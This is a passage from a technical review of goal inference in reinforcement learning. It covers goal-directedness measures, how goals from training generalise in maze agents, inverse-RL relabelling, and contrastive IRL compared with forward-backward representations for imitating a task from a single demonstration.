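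If the goal is unknown, the observer searches for the reward with the highest score. The search can't fully separate goals from the steps towards them. Suppose a driver's choices before noon affect whether she reaches the market only through where the car is at noon. MacDermott and colleagues prove that these choices must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the noon position as towards the market. An observer can therefore detect purpose before the trip ends, but a high score for a noon position, such as being on a bridge, doesn't show that she wanted to be there for its own sake.

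One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As the agent acted more randomly, its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best reward the program could find. Another test enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best reward found stayed high, because the optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal. An observer inferring intent from this behaviour would have chosen a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising.

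The score also depends on which goal the observer measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is the copying reward again. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. A system may also score low because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

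This calculation also has practical limits. Recordings alone aren't enough, because the observer has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The calculation may be intractable for large systems, and a search for the reward with a neural network may miss the best one, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Reading the goals of trained agents

Researchers know what they rewarded an agent for, but not necessarily what it learned to pursue. If the goal in every training maze is a red cross, an agent that seeks red things and one that seeks crosses behave identically there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished such agents by giving them new choices and observing which object each reached first. They didn't try to infer an agent's goal from part of its path.

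They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, and retrained most of them on another object afterwards. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs for each. To summarise the results, they gave every object a score for each agent, with

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the soft-optimal rule for a choice between two rewards. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, so this is good evidence that a list of rewards can summarise what they do in new mazes. It is weaker evidence for the exact exponential formula, because the 89.7% measures only whether the scores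 identified the object chosen more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model of training, in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage changes those values to maximise

p + τ h(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the goal object, h(p) is the entropy of that chance, and τ is the weight on entropy. The maximum is where the goal's score equals 1/τ. Without the entropy term, the score would keep growing.

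With τ = 0.2, for instance, training on a red cross raises its score from 0 to 5. If colour and shape are equally easy to learn, red and cross get 2.5 each. A red ring already scores 2.5, so training on it adds only 2.5, which brings red to 3.75 and ring to 1.25, while cross stays at 2.5. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent would choose the cross about 3.5 times as often as the ring, even though its latest training was to find rings. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their agents. Old values persisted, and shared features became stronger, so new features gained less value.

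The full model also estimates how easily agents learn each feature and confuse it with others. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of image-processing network, in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to that kind of network, so an observer couldn't assume that other agents share it.

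## Can a goal-reaching policy imitate a task from a single demonstration?

A policy that can already reach any goal needs only one demonstration to imitate a task, as long as it can infer which goal the demonstrator wanted. *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (2018) used an agent that did not make this inference. The agent explored on its own, learned to reach a target image from its current view, and then used the images in a demonstration as targets. An agent that follows a demonstration this way also copies its detours, so it would need to infer the goal to take a direct route.

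### Which task did a past trip serve?

Hindsight replay labels a trajectory with a place it reached. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, extended this to any family of tasks by treating the label as an inference about intent:

P(task | τ) ∝ P(task) × exp(total reward of τ for that task) / Z(task)

This is the rule for inferring a driver's destination, with a reward function in place of each destination. The partition function, Z(task), is large for tasks that are easy or have high rewards.

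Suppose a taxi firm scores trips on two tasks, an easy one in the city centre and a hard one in the hills. Trip A scores 10 on the easy task and 1 on the hard one, while trip B scores 8 and 3. If the firm labelled each trip with its highest-scoring task, it would label both easy and have no examples of the hard task. If these are the only possible trips, log Z is 10.13 for the easy task and 3.13 for the hard one. Subtracting these values leaves trip A with −0.13 and −2.13, and trip B with −2.13 and −0.13. With equal priors, the rule assigns A to the easy task and B to the hard one, each with a probability of 0.88.

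Labelling a trip with its final state is a special case in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal. Only one goal then has a probability above zero, so Z does not affect the label.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that relabelling never moves the data further from the ideal combination of tasks and trajectories, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds because the method can always keep the original labels. In six simulated goal-reaching tasks, their agents learned at least as quickly as agents that used final states, later states or random labels for relabelling, or did not relabel at all. Final-state labels did worse than random ones on some tasks. When the researchers made the rewards in two tasks extremely sparse, only their agents made progress.

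They also tested Z directly. They added a constant to the reward for one task of a simulated running robot, which should not affect what anyone infers. With Z, the constant cancels, because it raises the score and log Z equally. Without Z, the program gave too many trajectories that task's label, and a policy cloned from the relabelled data performed badly. (Anyone implementing the method should note that the printed estimate of log Z averages the exponentiated rewards but omits the logarithm.)

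### Practising self-chosen goals

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) applies the same idea to imitating an unfamiliar demonstrator. Its method, contrastive IRL, trains an agent without rewards or demonstrations. The agent sets its own goals, practises reaching them, and learns to recognise which goal a trajectory was aimed at. It can then infer the goal of a single demonstration and pursue that goal with no further training.

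Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a goal, run the current policy towards it, and store the trajectory.
2. Train a critic to recognise which later states follow which actions.
3. Train another network to predict how much entropy the policy will have in future.
4. Update the policy to favour actions that lead to the goal, with a bonus for present and future entropy.
5. Train a network to infer the goal from a trajectory.

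The agent chooses goals with a procedure called GoalKDE. It estimates how common each state is by placing a small bump at every recorded state and summing the bumps, then selects the stored state with the lowest total. MEGA is similar, but it first discards goals that are out of reach according to its critic.

The critic learns by contrast. The program draws a batch of recorded moves and pairs each one with a state from later in the same trajectory, usually a state soon afterwards. It then mixes up the pairs, and the critic has to match each move with its own later state. The critic's score f(s, a, g) is the product of two vectors, one for the move and one for the later state. With perfect training,

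exp(f(s, a, g)) = P(g comes later | s, a) / P(g)

If the harbour makes up 1% of all later states in the data, but 8% of those that follow a left turn and 2% of those that follow a right turn, the ratios are 8 and 2, so a policy heading for the harbour should turn left. Nobody has to specify a reward, because the chance of being at the goal serves as one.

These ratios cover only visits to the goal. A maximum-entropy policy is also rewarded for having several good options later on, so a separate network estimates future entropy. Temporal-difference learning trains this network by moving its prediction for each state towards the entropy at that step plus its discounted prediction for the next state.

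### Inferring the goal without computing Z

Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method is consistent, by which they mean that it infers the correct distribution over the demonstrator's goals. The proof starts with maximum-entropy IRL in the form

minimise E[ KL( p_E(τ | g) ‖ p\*(τ | g) ) ]

where p_E describes the demonstrator, p\* is the maximum-entropy model, and the average is over goals. If both have the same prior over goals, this equals the divergence between their joint distributions of trajectories and goals. The joint divergence splits into a term for how often each trajectory occurs and a term for which goal lies behind it.

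Computing p\*(τ | g) would require Z, which is intractable. But the program can sample from p\* by drawing a goal and running the trained policy. Wantlin and colleagues therefore train the goal network q to maximise

E[ log q(g | τ) ], with g drawn from the prior and τ from the policy for g

Up to a constant, this is the negative divergence between the distribution of the sampled pairs and the distribution the network assigns to them. An unrestricted network reaches the maximum when q is the true posterior.

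Z never appears because the samples are already normalised. Suppose the agent practises 1,000 trips to the market and 1,000 to the harbour, and crosses the bridge on 900 of the market trips and 100 of the harbour trips. A network trained on these trips learns that a car on the bridge is going to the market with probability 900/1,000 = 0.9, where the denominator is the total number of trips that crossed the bridge.

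The consistency guarantee shows only that the network learns to infer the goals of the agent's own trips. It covers a demonstrator only if the demonstrator behaves like the agent and has goals with the same frequencies. If the agent had practised 9,000 trips to the harbour instead, 900 of them would have crossed the bridge, and the network would give the market a probability of only 50%. GoalKDE selects rare places for the agent to practise reaching, so the agent's goals may have quite different frequencies from a demonstrator's.

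The proof also requires each trajectory to be labelled with the goal the agent was pursuing. However, the published pseudocode updates the goal network with the same batch as the critic, and that batch contains goals drawn from later in each trajectory. If the program does train the network on those goals, the network learns where the agent went rather than where it was trying to go. A trip meant for the hospital that ended at the market would then count as a trip to the market.

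In practice, the network looks at one move at a time and multiplies the resulting distributions:

q(g | τ) = Π q(g | sₜ, aₜ)

Wantlin and colleagues show that this form can represent the true posterior, because a trajectory's reward is a sum over its moves and log Z can be divided equally among them. But their network outputs Gaussians, and a product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, so the estimated posterior can't have separate peaks at two likely destinations.

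### When time spent is a poor guide

Wantlin and colleagues argue that a rival method is inconsistent because it infers where people want to be from how long they spend in each place. They point out that someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding doesn't enjoy flights twice as much as weddings.

The rival uses forward-backward representations. These also come from practice without rewards, but they cover every reward function, not just goals. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, describe how they work. A forward network F(s, a, z) and a backward network B(s) learn to satisfy

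F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ (discounted time policy z spends in s′ after s, a) / (how common s′ is in the training data)

The vector z describes a task, and policy z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. For a reward r, the right z is the average of r(s)B(s) over the training states. If the approximation were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for r, with no further learning.

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) explains that a user can specify the task with a reward, a goal state or a single demonstration. The simplest way to use a demonstration is to set z to the average of B over the states the demonstrator visited, which amounts to putting a reward on every visited state.

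Wantlin and colleagues' counterexample has two states, which we can picture as a car park and a main road. In the car park, a driver can wait or try to pull out, which works half the time. Once on the road, the driver stays there. The demonstrator always tries to pull out, so the share of discounted time spent in the car park is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)

With γ = 0.5, this is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Treating visits as rewards gives the car park a reward of 2/3 and the road 1/3. The best policy for those rewards is to wait in the car park forever, even though the demonstrator was trying to leave.

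This failure occurs only when the discount is below 2/3. At 0.99, the car park's share is only 2%, and the inferred policy is correct. But the threshold rises as leaving gets harder: it is 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability that pulling out works. For a driver who succeeds one time in ten, the failure occurs at any discount below 0.91.

The rule that Pirotta and colleagues use differs from the one in the counterexample in two ways that help it. First, it weights every state after the first equally, without discounting. In a ten-step demonstration of the original example, the driver spends an average of one step in the car park and nine on the road, so the rule would usually get the answer right. Second, it divides the demonstrator's visits to each state by how common that state is in the training data. If 80% of the training data came from the car park, even discounted counts would give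 the road a higher reward than the car park, 1.67 to 0.83. The rule can still fail, however. If the driver has a one-in-ten chance of pulling out at each step and the training data is evenly spread, the driver spends an average of 59% of a ten-step demonstration in the car park, and the rule wrongly gives the car park the higher reward.

Pirotta and colleagues offer other ways to choose z, and the counterexample doesn't apply to all of them. The scores below are the imitator's total reward as a percentage of the demonstrator's, averaged over 21 simulated maze and locomotion tasks with one demonstration each.

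| How the method chooses z | Two-state example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over visited states | Can fail | 68.8% |
| Make the demonstrated actions most probable | Correct | 68.2% |
| Match the demonstrator's future visits | Correct, with enough data | 50.9% |
| Pursue the state ten steps ahead | Correct unless the driver is still stuck then | 76.6% |

In their conference poster, Wantlin and colleagues blame a "faulty assumption that distribution matching is sufficient" for inferring the demonstrator's policy, but the actual mistake is to treat visits as rewards. In their example, matching the distribution of visits identifies the right policy, because a driver who waits spends all the time in the car park, while one who tries to leave spends two-thirds of it there when γ = 0.5.

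The table also suggests that the mistake mattered little on these tasks, since the rule that makes it scored as well as the rule that copies actions. This is probably because a robot rewarded for running spends most of its time running. The rule that makes the mistake also took less than five seconds per demonstration, while a conventional method that trained a new policy for each demonstration took about seven hours and scored 70.0%.

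### Bad luck and unfamiliar habits

The proof of consistency also relies on an assumption that fails when outcomes are random, as in the earlier gamble and in the counterexample. The proof defines p\* by the trajectory formula and assumes that a fully trained policy produces trajectories with those probabilities.

This can reverse the inference. For example, the driver who pulls out successfully one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing on all ten attempts. Assume that the reward at each step is twice the probability that the next state is the goal, the temperature is 1 and the priors are equal. After ten failures, the trajectory formula then favours the car park as the driver's goal by about 780 to 1. Under this formula, a driver who wanted the road would almost certainly have had better luck, so the failures count as evidence of wanting to stay. The causal-entropy model, which scores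 only the driver's choices, favours the road by about 80,000 to 1.

The algorithm samples by running the policy in the real environment instead of using the formula. This avoids computing Z, and it also means that attempts fail at their true rate in the data the network learns from. The algorithm is therefore sounder than its proof here. With good training and correct labels, the network would learn that a driver who keeps trying to pull out wants the road.

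Sampling can't help when the demonstrator's habits differ from the agent's. The agent has only practised reaching places, so it has no reason to avoid tolls. Suppose a driver who hates tolls goes to the airport by a long detour past the market. The agent has only gone that way on trips to the market, so the network will probably infer that the market is the goal, and more practice would make it assign that wrong answer a higher probability.

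The main experiments couldn't reveal this problem. Wantlin and colleagues used demonstrator policies trained with the same kind of contrastive learning as the imitator, so the two probably behaved in similar ways. The researchers say the method would need further work before it could be used with people.

### What the experiments compared

The main tests used three simulated robots: Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target; Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a target; and the ant, which walks to a position. The researchers sampled 2,000 goals for each robot and recorded one demonstration per goal. Contrastive IRL achieved a higher share of the demonstrator's reward than forward-backward representations, HILP (another reward-free method), and a simple rule that copies the action taken in the most similar demonstrated state.

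That result could come from better inference or from a better policy for reaching goals. To test which, Wantlin and colleagues gave both contrastive IRL and the forward-backward method the last state of the demonstration as the goal. The forward-backward method still achieved a small fraction of contrastive IRL's score. It did better than usual when given the goal that contrastive IRL had inferred, but it still scored lower than contrastive IRL. Most of the advantage therefore came from the policy, and the counterexample about inference explains little of it.

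The researchers suggest that reaching goals is easier to learn in the same training time than optimising every possible reward. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the forward-backward method. According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, the method's successes up to 2024 came from data collected by undirected exploration, on toy problems and relatively simple locomotion. Wantlin and colleagues trained one version online and another on 2,000 trajectories from the demonstrator, which are much less varied than exploration data.

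Treating the demonstrator's last state as the goal was a strong baseline. These robots can reach their goals and stay there, so the end of the demonstration shows what the demonstrator wanted. The same rule works in the car-park example once the driver gets out. Wantlin and colleagues note that it would fail on a jump, which ends with the robot back on the ground. It would also fail on a tossed ball, which passes through its target height without stopping there.

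Giving the policy the true goal raised its score considerably. Most of the shortfall on Pusher came from inferring the wrong goal, while the shortfall on the ant probably came from GoalKDE training on different goals from those in the test. In every environment, inferring the goal from one move at a time worked better than feeding the network the whole trajectory, and it allowed the estimate to improve as more of the demonstration became visible.

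GoalKDE nearly matched the demonstrator on Reacher. In three point-mass mazes, its lead over an agent trained directly on the test goals grew with the size of the maze. Despite the advantage of training on the test goals, that agent failed in the larger mazes, presumably because it rarely reached the distant ones.

In three further tasks, the ant had to run forwards, jump or flip rather than reach a position. The researchers therefore extended the definition of a goal to include the height and velocity of the ant's body, or its rate of rotation, so that moving upwards at a given speed could be a goal. The demonstrators were PPO policies trained on ordinary rewards, so they differed more from the imitator. All the methods fell short of the demonstrators, but contrastive IRL again came closest. Training took 600 million steps, compared with 30 million for walking to a position, and the researchers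 had to decide in advance which quantities might matter in a demonstration.

Wantlin and colleagues state only one random seed for training the policies. Testing on 2,000 goals shows how a trained policy's performance varies between goals, but not how much the result would vary between training runs. Pirotta and colleagues trained ten forward-backward models and repeated each imitation experiment with 20 seeds. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), a later study of imitation with these models, reports confidence intervals over five seeds.

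### A very small entropy bonus

Contrastive IRL is derived as a maximum-entropy method, but the experiments gave entropy a weight of only 0.00001. Restricting each of the ant's eight controls to a tenth of its range reduces entropy by 18.4 units, which at that weight lowers the policy's objective by only 0.000184. The policy is also trained to raise the critic's ratio, which averages about 1 over goals drawn from the data. The entropy bonus might affect behaviour far from a goal, where every action has a ratio close to zero, but elsewhere it does almost nothing to make the policy act randomly.

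Wantlin and colleagues report no run without the entropy term, so their results can't show whether it helped. The inference argument doesn't need the term. In the bridge example, the network learns the right probabilities from 900 market trips and 100 harbour trips whether the agent chose its routes at random for a bonus or for some other reason. Randomness would matter if a demonstrator did something unusual. If the agent always takes the same route to each address, the training data contain no examples of arriving by another road, so the network has to extrapolate when a demonstrator takes one.

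Testing this would require training agents at several entropy weights, including zero, and giving them demonstrations with detours and mistakes. The published comparisons of GoalKDE varied coverage entropy, the spread of practice goals.
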